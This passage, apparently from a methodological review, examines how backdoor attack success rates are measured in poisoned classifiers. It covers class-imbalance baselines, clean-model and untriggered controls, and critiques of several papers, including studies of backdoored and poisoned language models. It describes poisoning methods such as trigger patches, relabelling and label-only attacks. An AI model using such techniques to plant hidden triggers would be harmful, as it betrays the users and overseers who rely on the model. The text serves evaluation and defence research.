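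Perhaps Shen and colleagues instead measured how often hateful sentences received the common label. A baseline near 90% would then be plausible, because a classifier would tend to predict the common label and the rewriting might soften abusive language. But if the poisoned Bible-style results came from the earlier paper, they would describe an attack in the other direction.

Another possible explanation for the style results on all three datasets is that the figures for clean models are accuracies. Clean models in Qi and colleagues' tests classified 88–93% of the original sentences correctly, so an accuracy of 79–91% after rewriting would be unsurprising. The same figures would be much stranger as success rates. On AG's News, where Qi and colleagues chose "World" as the target, clean models would have to label more than 80% of rewritten sports, business and science articles as world news.

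If the figures are accuracies, clean models misclassified only 15–21% of the restyled SST-2 sentences. That would agree well with Gupta and colleagues, whose poisoned BERT gave the target label to 17.0% of negative sentences in the Bible style. But Shen and colleagues call the figures success rates, so reading them as accuracies remains a conjecture until someone repeats the experiment. For now, their 25–48% for the grammatical trigger on SST-2 is better evidence of a high baseline than their 80–90% for style triggers.

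### When almost every transaction is legitimate

In the fraud experiments in *CatBack*, a model would approve nearly every credit card transaction even without an attack. The public dataset contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or 0.173%.

Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training data and tested four models: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural networks TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. When the target was "legitimate", ten of the twelve raw ASRs at poisoning rates of 1–5% were between 99.85% and 99.88%.

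Tajalli and colleagues appear to report all-inputs rates. Their formula doesn't specify whether the rates include the target class, but their results on the much smaller bank marketing dataset fit the full test set. That dataset has 11,162 rows, and their other row counts imply that a fifth of them, or 2,233, were used for testing. One ASR on this dataset is 99.96%, which is what one failure in 2,233 would give. The non-target class has only about 1,050 test rows, so one failure among those would have given 99.90%. Two other results also match whole numbers of rows out of 2,233, since 87.33% is 1,950 rows and 95.39% is 2,130.

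The fraud results support the same conclusion. A fifth of the credit card data is 56,962 transactions, of which about 98 should be frauds. If the ASR were computed on only those 98, one failure would lower it to 98.98%, so no single test could produce 99.86%. An average over many runs could, but Tajalli and colleagues don't mention averaging.

It is possible to estimate how many frauds the attack got through, on the assumption that the model still approves every legitimate transaction when the trigger is present. With the earlier formula for the all-inputs rate, the non-target rate is

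$$A_{\text{nt}} = \frac{0.9986 - 0.99827}{0.00173} \approx 0.19$$

The model rejected 0.14% of the triggered transactions, or about 80. If all 80 were frauds, it accepted only about 18 of the 98 frauds. This result is sensitive to small changes in the raw ASR. An ASR of 99.85% would imply a success rate of 13% on frauds, and 99.88% would imply 31%.

A clean model could approve that many frauds by mistake. The clean FT-Transformer was 99.95% accurate, which leaves about 28 errors in a test set of this size. If all of these were missed frauds, the model approved 29% of the frauds without any trigger. It could therefore have labeled up to 99.88% of the whole test set "legitimate", so an ASR of 99.86% doesn't show that the attack had any effect.

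The estimate would be wrong if the model rejected legitimate transactions when they carried the trigger. For instance, an attack that got all 98 frauds approved would also score 99.86% if the model rejected 80 legitimate transactions. This seems unlikely, because the clean model made only about 28 errors in total and the attacker designed the trigger to make approval more likely, but it can't be ruled out from the published rate alone.

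Both results outside the narrow range come from TabNet, and neither provides better evidence. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its ASR was 99.98% and its clean accuracy 99.85%. At 5%, the ASR was 100.0% and the accuracy 99.83%. A classifier that approves every transaction would also have an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 99.83%. The most successful attack on this target may therefore have produced a model that no longer detects fraud.

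A test of a defence gives a further clue to the size of the baseline. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned an FT-Transformer with "fraud" as the target, then removed 90% of the neurons in some of its layers and retrained it briefly. The ASR fell to 0.15%, meaning that the model labelled about 85 of the 56,962 triggered transactions as fraud, slightly fewer than the number of real frauds. Clean accuracy was 99.95%.

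This pruned model would have had an ASR of 99.85% if it had been scored with "legitimate" as the target. That is within the range that Tajalli and colleagues report for successful attacks on the same target, although the pruning seems to have removed the backdoor. The comparison isn't exact, because they optimize a separate trigger for each target label.

Their results with "fraud" as the target are far more convincing, because so few transactions are frauds. At poisoning rates of 1–5%, the raw ASR was 99.87–99.99% for FT-Transformer, SAINT and XGBoost, and 95.15–99.95% for TabNet. It also reached 100.0% on a model built automatically with Google's AutoML service. CatBack can clearly implant a strong backdoor in a fraud detector, but its results don't show how well it works when the target is the majority class.

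### Less extreme class shares

Including target-class samples in the ASR also affects comparisons on less imbalanced data. In the census income data, 76% of people are in the lower income class. With 1% poisoning, CatBack's raw ASR on SAINT was 90.99% when the lower class was the target and 92.35% when the higher class was, so the attack appears to work about equally well in both directions.

If triggered inputs of the target class keep their label, however, the non-target rates are 62% for the majority-class target and 90% for the minority-class target. The raw rates are much closer together because they also count people who already belong to the target class. Those people add 76 percentage points when the target is the majority class, but only 24 when it is the minority class.

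The baseline also matters when one of the attacks in a comparison fails. Tajalli and colleagues compared CatBack with Tabdoor, an earlier attack by Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2024). With the higher income class as the target and 2% poisoning, CatBack's attack success rate on the census data was 93–99.6%. Tabdoor's was 15.16% on FT-Transformer, 17.49% on SAINT, 18.61% on XGBoost and 2.02% on TabNet.

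In this dataset, 24% of people already belong to the target class, so a perfect clean model that ignored the trigger would have scored 24%. Tabdoor's scores are all below that, so they give no evidence of a working backdoor, even a weak one. On TabNet, the trigger seems to have pushed predictions away from the target label. This contributes to CatBack's lead of 95 percentage points over Tabdoor on that model. Its lead over a perfect clean model would be 73 points.

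Tabdoor reports a high baseline on nearly balanced data. Pleiter and colleagues tested clean models on the Higgs boson data, a two-class set of particle collisions split 47% to 53%. Their trigger set three important features in each row to their most common values. The clean models then gave the target label to nearly 90% of the test set.

Pleiter and colleagues explain that such results occur because, with two classes, every misclassified input can count as a success. They equate a clean model's ASR with one minus its accuracy. That would be correct if ASR were measured only on non-target inputs and the model were equally accurate on both classes, but they define ASR over a fully triggered dataset, which apparently includes the target class.

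Ordinary errors are too rare to produce a rate near 90%. The neural networks were 77–79% accurate on this dataset, so they misclassified at most 23% of untriggered inputs. If the rate includes both classes and the models still classified all target-class inputs as the target, they must also have classified about 80% of the non-target inputs that way. The trigger probably caused this, because it replaces three of the features the models rely on most.

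Pleiter and colleagues did not see the same effect on the forest cover data, which they attribute to the models' higher accuracy and the larger number of classes. The target class was also rare, at 6,075 training rows (about 1.6% of the total). On the Higgs data, by contrast, poisoning could raise the ASR by only about ten percentage points before it reached 100%.

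## Does class imbalance strengthen backdoors or only raise the measured rate?

*RPP* reports higher attack success rates (ASR) on imbalanced data than on balanced data and concludes that highly imbalanced datasets are "intrinsically more vulnerable" to backdoors. Imbalance may help a model learn the trigger, so that the same attack plants a stronger backdoor. But a model trained on imbalanced data also predicts the most common label more often in general, which raises the raw ASR whenever that label is the target. Testing a clean model on triggered inputs can help distinguish these explanations. The clean model should still rarely predict the target label if imbalance strengthens the backdoor, but its rate should rise along with the poisoned model's if imbalance only raises the measured rate.

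### One backdoor at three class ratios

Suppose an attacker backdoors the message filter so that the trigger lowers a message's hostility score by 1. The trigger has no effect on a clean filter, and the target label is "harmless". The table shows the share of triggered abusive messages that each filter lets through.

| Harmless : abusive | Clean filter | Filter with the backdoor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
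| 1:1 | 16% | 50% | 34 points |
| 9:1 | 54% | 86% | 32 points |
| 99:1 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The backdoor is the same in every row, but its raw ASR rises from 50% to 99%. Someone who saw only the raw ASR would conclude that imbalance had made the backdoor much stronger.

Imbalance can also help the attacker without changing what the model has learned about the trigger. Suppose the two groups of messages are four standard deviations apart and the backdoor lowers the score by two. Going from 1:1 to 9:1 then raises the baseline from 2% to 7% and the raw ASR from 50% to 71%. The difference grows from 48 to 64 points because the trigger moves many messages close to the threshold, where the filter's bias toward "harmless" determines the result. An attacker would reasonably call this a more effective attack, so both explanations can be true.

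### Relabelling rare digits as zeros

*RPP* reports the most direct experiment. It keeps all the zeros in the MNIST training set and cuts each of the other nine digits to the same smaller number of images. At an imbalance ratio of 200, this leaves about 6,000 zeros and 30 images of each other digit, so zeros make up 96% of the data. For the BadNets attack, it adds the trigger to the same number of images from each of the nine rare classes and relabels them as zeros.

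In one set of tests with the poisoning rate fixed at 0.3% and only very weak triggers, the raw ASR of all nine attacks rose with the imbalance ratio.

| Attack | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 200 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.8% | 14.5% | 21.8% | 8.0 |
| Blend | 16.3% | 18.8% | 22.9% | 6.6 |
| Trojan | 29.4% | 30.6% | 35.6% | 6.2 |
| SIG | 29.0% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 9.2 |
| Adaptive Blend | 22.7% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 7.7 |
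| Adaptive patch | 20.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 12.9 |
| WaNet | 35.8% | 46.0% | 55.1% | 19.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 28.6% | 36.9% | 48.6% | 20.0 |
| ISSBA | 30.2% | 47.6% | 53.3% | 23.1 |

*RPP* doesn't report a clean model's ASR in this or its other experiments, or specify whether the ASR counts triggered zeros. The researchers left the test set unchanged, and 9.8% of its images are zeros. If the ASR includes them, a perfect clean model would score 9.8%, and BadNets on balanced data would score four points more. The non-target rate would then rise from about 4% to 13% with imbalance.

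Ordinary mistakes would explain the whole BadNets result at a ratio of 200 only if a clean model labeled 13% of the other digits as zeros, or 22% if the ASR already excludes zeros. Neither rate would be surprising for a network trained on 30 examples of each of those digits and 6,000 zeros.

The models' performance on ordinary images doesn't rule this out. *RPP* reports that performance as AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank members of a class above non-members. The BadNets model still has an AUC of 98.9% at a ratio of 200, but AUC doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between classes. For example, the clean message filter has an AUC of 92% at both 1:1 and 9:1, although it lets through far more abusive messages at 9:1.

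Still, ordinary mistakes can't easily explain why some attacks gained so much more than others. ISSBA gained almost four times as many points as Trojan, although the two had similar rates on balanced data. If the triggers had no effect on a clean model, its baseline would rise by the same amount for all nine attacks. Either imbalance strengthened some backdoors more than others, or some triggers cause a clean model to make more mistakes when its training data is imbalanced.

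Another test in *RPP* gives better evidence of a real effect. The researchers varied the size of the BadNets trigger, measured as the total change to the pixels, again with 0.3% poisoning.

| Imbalance ratio | Size 0.8 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 6 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 52.3% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 30.5% | 38.3% | 49.4% | 84.8% | 99.8% |
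| 100 | 23.0% | 39.6% | 52.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 200 | 36.0% | 49.2% | 68.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At a ratio of 100, the smallest trigger reached 23.0%. Poisoning is unlikely to make a model predict the target less often, so ordinary mistakes at this ratio probably account for no more than 23 points. That leaves at least 77 points for the trigger of size 4, compared with at most 39 on balanced data. A higher rate of ordinary mistakes can't explain this gap. The larger pattern might by itself push a clean but imbalanced model towards "zero", and only a test on such a model could rule this out.

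The results for small triggers are much less reliable. At a ratio of 200, BadNets reached 21.8% with triggers smaller than 0.8 and 36.0% with a trigger of exactly 0.8. This 14-point difference is larger than the 8-point rise in the first table. *RPP* averages its results over several runs but doesn't report how much they varied.

With full-strength triggers on CIFAR-10, imbalance made no visible difference, since BadNets reached an ASR of 100.0% at ratios of both 1 and 200. A difference appeared only when the researchers added random noise to the triggered images. With heavy noise, the ASR fell to 68.3% on balanced data but only to 93.1% at a ratio of 200. Imbalance may have made the backdoor more robust, but noise can also make a clean model predict the common class more often. Testing a clean model on the same noisy images would show how much of the 93.1% comes from this effect.

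### Fixed rate, fixed number or fixed share

"The same attack" on balanced and imbalanced data can mean several things. The table compares balanced MNIST with a version that has an imbalance ratio of 200, using "zero" as the target class.

| What stays the same | Balanced data | Ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate of 0.3% | 180 poisoned images | 18 poisoned images |
| 18 poisoned images | poisoning rate of 0.03% | poisoning rate of 0.3% |
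| 10% of the target class | 600 images, 1% of the data | 600 images, nearly 10% of the data |

*RPP* tested BadNets with a fixed poisoning rate and with a fixed number of poisoned images, and the ASR rose with imbalance both times. The fixed rate is the harder test because it leaves the attacker with a tenth as many poisoned images as on balanced data. But it doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance. The 18 poisoned images come from only 270 images of digits other than the target, so about 7% of these carry the trigger, compared with 0.3% on balanced data. The imbalanced training set is also about a tenth of the size. Testing on a balanced set of 6,000 images would show how much of the effect comes from having less data.

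The size of the target class also limits clean-label attackers. Abad and colleagues note that poisoning a whole class in CIFAR-100 affects only 1% of the data. If the target were one of the rare digits in the imbalanced MNIST set, poisoning 10% of that class would alter three images.

Which classes the poisoned images come from may matter too. Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, studied an existing method for choosing which images to poison. As they made the trigger fainter, the chosen images were spread less evenly across classes, and the ASR varied more from class to class. They attribute this variation to the uneven selection, although a fainter trigger could also increase the variation directly.

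### Do rare target classes make attacks weaker?

If a bias towards common labels were the main cause of high ASRs, attacks on rare target classes should do worse. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on four classes of different sizes in GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The attacks were clean-label and used SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image. Each one poisoned 10% of the target class's images, chosen either at random or by looking for unusual members of the class.

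| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Target's share of the test set | ASR, random choice | ASR, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 5.7% | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 90 | 3.3% | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.2% | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 0.5% | 16.30% | 27.75% |

These appear to be all-inputs rates. The largest of these classes makes up 720 of the 12,630 images in the public test set, or 5.7%. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked that class with BadNets, poisoning a randomly chosen 5%, 10% and 20% of its images, the ASR was 5.72%, 5.80% and 6.13% respectively. An attack that never worked would still score about 5.7%, and none of their BadNets results on this dataset is lower.

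The baseline therefore almost completely explains the low BadNets scores but hardly affects the SIG results. If triggered images of the target class keep their label, the non-target rates with random choice are about 45%, 42%, 0.5% and 16%, so the attack itself was weaker on the two rare classes.

The smaller number of poisoned images is a likely reason, but it can't be the only one, since 15 images worked better than 30. With only one class of each size, any effect of class size is hard to separate from the effect of the sign's appearance.

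Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared attacks that poison different amounts of data in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*. They trained models on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, using extra image augmentation to help the rare classes. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and IAB, which generates a different trigger for each image, change the labels of the images they poison, while SIG and the label-consistent attack keep the original labels. The poisoning rates come from the paper's supplementary material.

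| Attack | Poisoned share | Common target | Medium target | Rare target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10% of the training set | 95.05% | 95.82% | 96.59% |
| IAB | 10% of the training set | 93.49% | 92.33% | 93.91% |
| SIG | 50% of the target class | 90.81% | 84.60% | 41.43% |
| Label-consistent | 50% of the target class | 86.67% | 94.81% | 33.71% |

The attacks that change labels worked slightly better on rare targets, while the clean-label attacks worked far worse. If the class sizes shrink by a constant factor, the training set has about 14,000 images. WaNet and IAB then poison about 1,400 images whatever the target, while the clean-label attacks poison 2,500 images when the target is the largest class but only 50 when it is the smallest. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor clean-label results to this shortage of poisoned images. They suggest that WaNet does well on rare targets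 because poisoned images outnumber the class's genuine images, which makes the link between trigger and label easier to learn.

Class imbalance doesn't strengthen backdoors in general. It can severely weaken a clean-label attack that targets a rare class, and an attack that changes labels can succeed whether its target class is common or rare.

The supplement also shows that class bias contributed to some of these rates. The researchers repeated the experiment with logit adjustment, which corrects a model's bias toward common classes. IAB's ASR fell from 93.49% to 74.83% for the common target but rose from 93.91% to 97.50% for the rare one. The largest drop was for triggered images from rare classes, from 92.26% to 64.06%, as expected if some of those images had received the common label partly because it was common. WaNet's ASR for the common target fell by only three points, and SIG's hardly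 changed.

This doesn't measure the baseline, because some of the images that logit adjustment corrected may have received the target label only because of both the trigger and the model's bias, like the close cases in the message filter. A clean model would classify those images correctly.

The baseline matters most when an attack usually fails. On a long-tailed set of ten ImageNet classes, WaNet's success rate was 30.44% with a common target and 17.78% with a rare one, according to the supplement, or 137 and 80 of 450 non-target images. With the common target, 88 of the 137 successes came from the 200 images of rare classes. The same model misclassified 128 of those 200 images without a trigger. If the model assigned enough of those 128 images to the target class, these mistakes would account for all 88 successes.

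### How the baseline distorts rankings

Suppose attack A has a raw ASR of 92% and attack B has 85%. A clean model gives the target label to 60% of inputs carrying A's trigger and 3% of inputs carrying B's. Attack A then raises the rate 32 points above its baseline and attack B raises it 82 points, so B has a much larger effect even though A has the higher raw ASR.

Subtracting the baseline reverses a ranking only when the baselines differ by more than the raw ASRs do. Here the baselines differ by 57 points and the ASRs by 7. Two attacks with the same baseline keep their order, so comparisons on one dataset with one target are fairly reliable if neither trigger has much effect on a clean model. Otherwise, each attack needs its own baseline.

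The long-tailed CIFAR-10 results contain a reversal of this kind. With a common class as the target, IAB led SIG by 93.49% to 90.81%, but after logit adjustment SIG led by 90.47% to 74.83%. Retraining with logit adjustment may have changed more than the class bias, particularly for IAB, which trains its trigger generator together with the model. But the original ranking clearly depended on a bias toward common classes, which a developer might well correct.

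An attack can look stronger on one dataset than on another even when it works on neither. Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of 11.26% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and 6.66% on GTSRB, using two similar transformer models and randomly chosen images. The target class makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 5.7% of the GTSRB test set, so if these are all-inputs rates, both are only about one point above a perfect clean model's rate.

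The same problem affects comparisons between target classes, as in the census income results. Averaging the ASR over several targets hides the differences between their baselines without removing them.

The baseline also counts towards any fixed cut-off on the raw ASR. *RPP* treats defences as unnecessary when the ASR is below 50%, but in the message filter at 9:1, a clean model's ASR is already above 50%.

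### What is the lowest ASR a defence can reach?

A defence that completely removes a backdoor should lower the poisoned model's ASR to the clean model's baseline, which may be far above zero. For the filter at 9:1, that means a drop from 86% to 54%. A reader who expects zero would think the defence had mostly failed.

A defence can also lower the ASR without affecting the backdoor. Suppose the developer retrains the same filter on equal numbers of harmless and abusive messages. If the trigger still lowers every score by 1, the ASR falls from 86% to 50%. By raw ASR, rebalancing looks better than removing the backdoor completely, which leaves 54%. But the rebalanced filter would let through only 16% of abusive messages without the backdoor, so the trigger still adds 34 points.

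Logit adjustment, which is designed to improve accuracy on rare classes, has a similar effect in practice. *RPP* found that it lowered the ASR of BadNets from 99.7% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 200. Conversely, if a defence damages accuracy on rare classes by pushing more of their images into a common target class, the ASR may stay high after the backdoor has gone.

Published evaluations rarely include the figures needed to detect this. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences report ASR but only 48% report clean accuracy, compared with 80% and 39% at security conferences. Many papers leave out the ASR before the defence, and most don't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. They recommend reporting that effect, including clean accuracy. On imbalanced data, clean accuracy alone isn't enough, because it can hide failures on a rare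 class.

As a control, they applied 13 defences to CIFAR-100 models trained without any poisoning and measured ASRs between 0.0% and 0.8%. With 100 equal classes, this floor is so low that it hardly affects the results. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, for example, the defence NAD still left an ASR of 32.0%, almost all of it above the floor.

The AIBD defence had the lowest figure in that control, 0.0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 3.6%. An ASR below the clean model's baseline therefore does not necessarily indicate a better defence, because the defended model may have stopped predicting the target label even when that label is correct.

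Defences that search the training data for poisoned examples avoid most of these problems, because researchers can score them by how many they find. The evidence that imbalance helps attackers is stronger here. In *RPP*, activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in a network's internal features, found 97.8% of the BadNets-poisoned images in balanced CIFAR-10 but none at an imbalance ratio of 200. The researchers attribute this to both the imbalance and the small number of poisoned images. Another detector, SCALE-UP, flags images whose predicted label stays the same when it brightens their pixels. At a ratio of 100 on MNIST, it flagged every poisoned image but also 84.3% of the clean ones, because a model biased towards one class gives clean images stable predictions too.

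## Which control isolates the effect of the trigger?

Subtracting a baseline from the raw ASR leaves the effect of whatever differs between the attack and the control. If the control is a clean model, the difference measures the effect of the poisoned training data. To measure what the trigger does to a particular model, the control has to be that same model on untriggered inputs. In one published experiment, the estimated effect is about 95 percentage points with the clean-model control and zero with the untriggered-input control.

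An evaluator can choose from at least five controls.

| Control | Same as in the attack | Different from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, triggered inputs | Test inputs and trigger | Training data |
| Poisoned model, untriggered inputs | Model and test inputs | No trigger at test time |
| Labels-only model (trained on the same relabelled examples without the trigger), triggered inputs | Test inputs, trigger and training labels | No trigger in the training data |
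| Poisoned model, unfamiliar pattern of similar size | Model, test inputs and size of the disturbance | The pattern itself |
| Constant majority classifier | Class shares | Everything else |

### Trucks that sound like cars

The conflicting results come from *Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle sounds mentioned earlier. In it, Harrison Dahme trained a small network on about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. The network receives each recording as a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. For the backdoor attack, Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings in the training set as cars and stamped a white 12×12-pixel patch on their spectrograms.

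The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the patch added nothing. That rate is close to the 95.7% from the label-flipping attack, which used no patch. The attack looks almost total if the poisoned model is compared with the clean model, whose rate Dahme gives as about 0%.

Dahme attributes this to the small number of truck samples in the training set. There were only about 182, and relabelling removed about 26% of them, so the model could no longer learn what trucks sound like.

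Losing examples is probably only part of the explanation, since 134 correctly labelled trucks remained. Contradictory labels may have mattered more. Suppose 182 trucks and 90 cars in the training set sound much the same. Before the attack, the best answer for that sound is "truck". After it, 134 of these recordings are labelled "truck" and 138 are labelled "car", so the best answer becomes "car". But this change needs at least 86 similar-sounding cars. If 48 new labels were enough to change the answer for almost every truck, most trucks must already have sounded a lot like cars, and a clean model would have confused many of them too.

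That makes the clean model's rate of about 0% doubtful, and so does its overall accuracy of 87.6%. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so if the model recognised every car, the other 15.6% contributed only 3.2 points of accuracy, which means it recognised about 20% of the other vehicles. If it recognised 95% of cars, it recognised about 48% of the others. A model this weak on rare vehicles would probably mistake many trucks for cars.

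Trucks are probably not an exception, given the backdoored model's accuracy. If the clean model had recognised every truck, misclassifying nearly all of them after the attack would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The backdoored model's accuracy was 87.44%, only about 0.2 points below the clean model's. Unless it improved on other vehicles, it misclassified fewer than one in ten trucks that the clean model had classified correctly. The clean model may therefore have missed most trucks already, in which case the attack changed far less than 95% of the answers. The stated 0% could still be correct if the clean model mistook trucks for buses, but Dahme reports no results by class for that model.

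*Poisoned Acoustics* is a short preprint by a single author, and another of its figures is inconsistent. Dahme lists 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, more than the training set contained.

The identical rates with and without the patch also don't prove that the model ignored the patch. A rate of 94.87% is 37 out of 39 trucks, so the patch could have changed at most two more predictions to "car". The model may still have learned to associate the patch with "car", because every patched spectrogram in the training data had that label. Putting the patch on buses and trams would be a better test, if the model doesn't already classify most of them as cars.

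### What does a clean model rule out?

Shen and colleagues subtract a clean model's attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs from the poisoned model's ASR on the same inputs. They call the result the attack success rate difference and treat it as the trigger's contribution to the ASR. But poisoning can change a model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on the trigger. If a clean model did classify almost no trucks as cars, Dahme's labels-only model would have a difference of about 95 points, even though its training data contained no trigger.

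In their survey of attacks on language models, Li and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that produce abnormal behaviour only under a particular condition from those that change the model's behaviour more broadly, and they note that one attack can do both. Subtracting a clean model's rate from the backdoored model's rate leaves the two effects combined.

This control is much better for measuring what the trigger does without a backdoor. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in trained image classifiers by changing their weights. They then optimized a change to the image as the trigger and tested the original and backdoored versions of each model on the same triggered images. The table shows four of their results for a vision transformer.

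| Original class → target | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 89 points |
| Melanoma → dermatofibroma (skin lesions) | 52% | 97% | 45 points |
| Car → truck (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
| Fat tissue → background (tissue slides) | 96% | 100% | 4 points |

All four backdoored models have a high raw ASR, but in the last two cases the trigger worked almost as well on a clean model. Comparing triggered images with untriggered ones would not reveal this. It would correctly show that the trigger has a large effect, but not that this effect hardly depends on the backdoor.

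The baseline can also vary greatly between triggers for the same pair of classes. In another of Eggen and colleagues' tests, a clean model's average rate over ten random seeds was 53%, with a margin of error of 30 points. This implies that some triggers fooled the clean model nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a baseline measured with one trigger would be a poor estimate for the others.

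For the same reason, an evaluator who varies the trigger's size should test a clean model at every size. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) pasted square patches at random positions on ImageNet photographs. The poisoned models' error rate on patched images rose from 37% to 56% to 88% as the patch grew from 15 to 30 to 60 pixels across. They note that a larger patch may hide the object, but they report a clean model's result only for the 30-pixel patch, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from hidden objects.

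When an attacker optimizes the trigger on a clean model, the evaluator needs a different clean model as the control. Otherwise the trigger may exploit quirks of that model and make the baseline too high. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses two clean networks trained from different starting weights, one to generate triggers and the other to test them. Some of the triggers had no effect on the clean test network but worked on a poisoned one, as a simple backdoor trigger should.

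### The same model without the trigger

Testing the poisoned model on the same inputs without the trigger takes the least compute of any control, because it needs no extra training. Comparing the results with and without the trigger removes the effects of relabelling, class bias and ordinary mistakes, as long as those effects are the same in both tests. Since each input appears in both tests, the evaluator can also identify which answers changed.

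*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports rates with and without the trigger for language models that receive harmful requests. The untriggered rate shows whether the model has become less safe in general, and the triggered rate shows whether the backdoor makes it even less safe.

Both that paper and *Poisoned Acoustics* use "clean ASR" for a poisoned model's rate on untriggered inputs, while Shen and colleagues use "clean" for a clean model's rate on *triggered* inputs. A reader who subtracts a "clean" rate without checking its definition may therefore use the wrong control.

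Papers that don't report the untriggered rate sometimes give enough information to set an upper bound on it. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), poisoned CIFAR-10 models correctly classified 91.77% of untriggered images from the class under attack, so at most 8.23% of these images can have received the target label. The average ASR was 82.05%, so the trigger added at least 73.8 percentage points.

### Removing the trigger from the training data

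The labels-only model tests whether the attack needed a trigger in its training data. It is most useful when the attacker relabels a large share of a small class, as with the trucks. In the *RPP* experiment on imbalanced MNIST, about 7% of the rare digits carried the trigger and the label "zero". A model trained on the same labels without the trigger would show how much the relabeling alone increased the number of digits classified as zeros.

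This control can give the wrong answer when the attack never puts the trigger in the training data. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), an attack called FLIP changed only the labels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set. The trigger then worked on 99.4% of test images, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points.

FLIP imitates an ordinary backdoor. As *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* explains, the attacker trains models on images that carry the trigger and records how the models change during training. The attacker then uses these records to choose which labels to change in a dataset without the trigger. A labels-only control would be identical to the attack, so subtracting its success rate would give an effect of zero for a trigger that almost always works.

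In a hidden-trigger attack, Saha and colleagues altered images of the target class so that a network's internal features for them resembled those of patched images from another class. The altered images kept their correct labels and didn't visibly contain the patch, so an evaluator also can't build a control by removing the trigger and keeping the changed labels. The evaluator would have to compare the attack with a clean model or with untriggered inputs.

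### Trying a different pattern

Adding an unfamiliar pattern of similar size to the inputs shows whether the poisoned model responds to this trigger in particular or to any disturbance. This matters on imbalanced data because a disturbance may push predictions towards the majority class. If a random patch produces the target label almost as often as the real trigger, the raw ASR is weak evidence of what the model learned from poisoning.

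Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a version of this test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then measured how often the models did not switch after a similar but distinct trigger. Poisoning didn't reduce this rate in the attacks they examined, so the backdoor responded specifically to the original trigger.

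A high rate for the substitute pattern is harder to interpret, because it could come from the general disturbance or from the substitute activating the backdoor. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun et al., 2020) shows that working alternative triggers can be created without the original trigger or the training data. If the substitute also activates the backdoor, subtracting its rate removes part of the backdoor's effect.

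However, Sun and Agarwal searched for patterns that would work, so their result doesn't mean that a random patch would work too. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives some evidence that the difference between searched and random patterns matters. Backdoored models rarely chose the attacker's label when images were altered to cause any error at all, but they often chose it when the changes targeted that label. The paper cautions that even the targeted changes might succeed without the backdoor, by exploiting some unrelated weakness.

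Random patterns are therefore a better choice than optimized ones. Also testing them on a clean model would help explain a high rate. Experiments that use many triggers already have suitable patterns. The *Sleeper Agent* test used a different random patch in each of 24 runs, so each model could be tested with the patches from the other 23.

### Baselines that need no measurement

The constant majority classifier requires no training or testing, but it provides no information about the model or the trigger. Its attack success rate is 100% when the target is the majority class, so subtracting it would leave every attack with an effect of zero or less. For any other target, the rate is 0% and subtracting it changes nothing.

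Other baselines that require no measurement have similar problems. In *Hide in Plain Sight*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) use backdoors to help people find out whether a company trained a model on their data. The data owner has no clean version of the company's model, so Chen and colleagues assume that a clean model would choose the target label with probability $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes.

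Assuming a baseline of $1/k$ for $k$ classes gives 10% for CIFAR-10, but the measured rate for a clean ResNet-18 was 0.41%. For a dataset with 200 classes, the assumed rate is 0.5% and the measured rate was 0.66%. The assumed rate can therefore be too high or too low even when the classes are the same size. For the six vehicle classes it would be 17%, although 84% of the recordings are cars.

### Combining the model and the input

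An evaluator with both a clean and a poisoned model can test each with and without the trigger. Suppose the shares of non-target inputs that receive the target label are as follows.

| | Without trigger | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Poisoned model | 28% | 90% | 62 points |
| Difference | 8 points | 55 points | 47 points |

Poisoning the training data raised the rate at which triggered inputs receive the target label by 55 points. This poisoning effect includes the 8 points that poisoning added even without the trigger.

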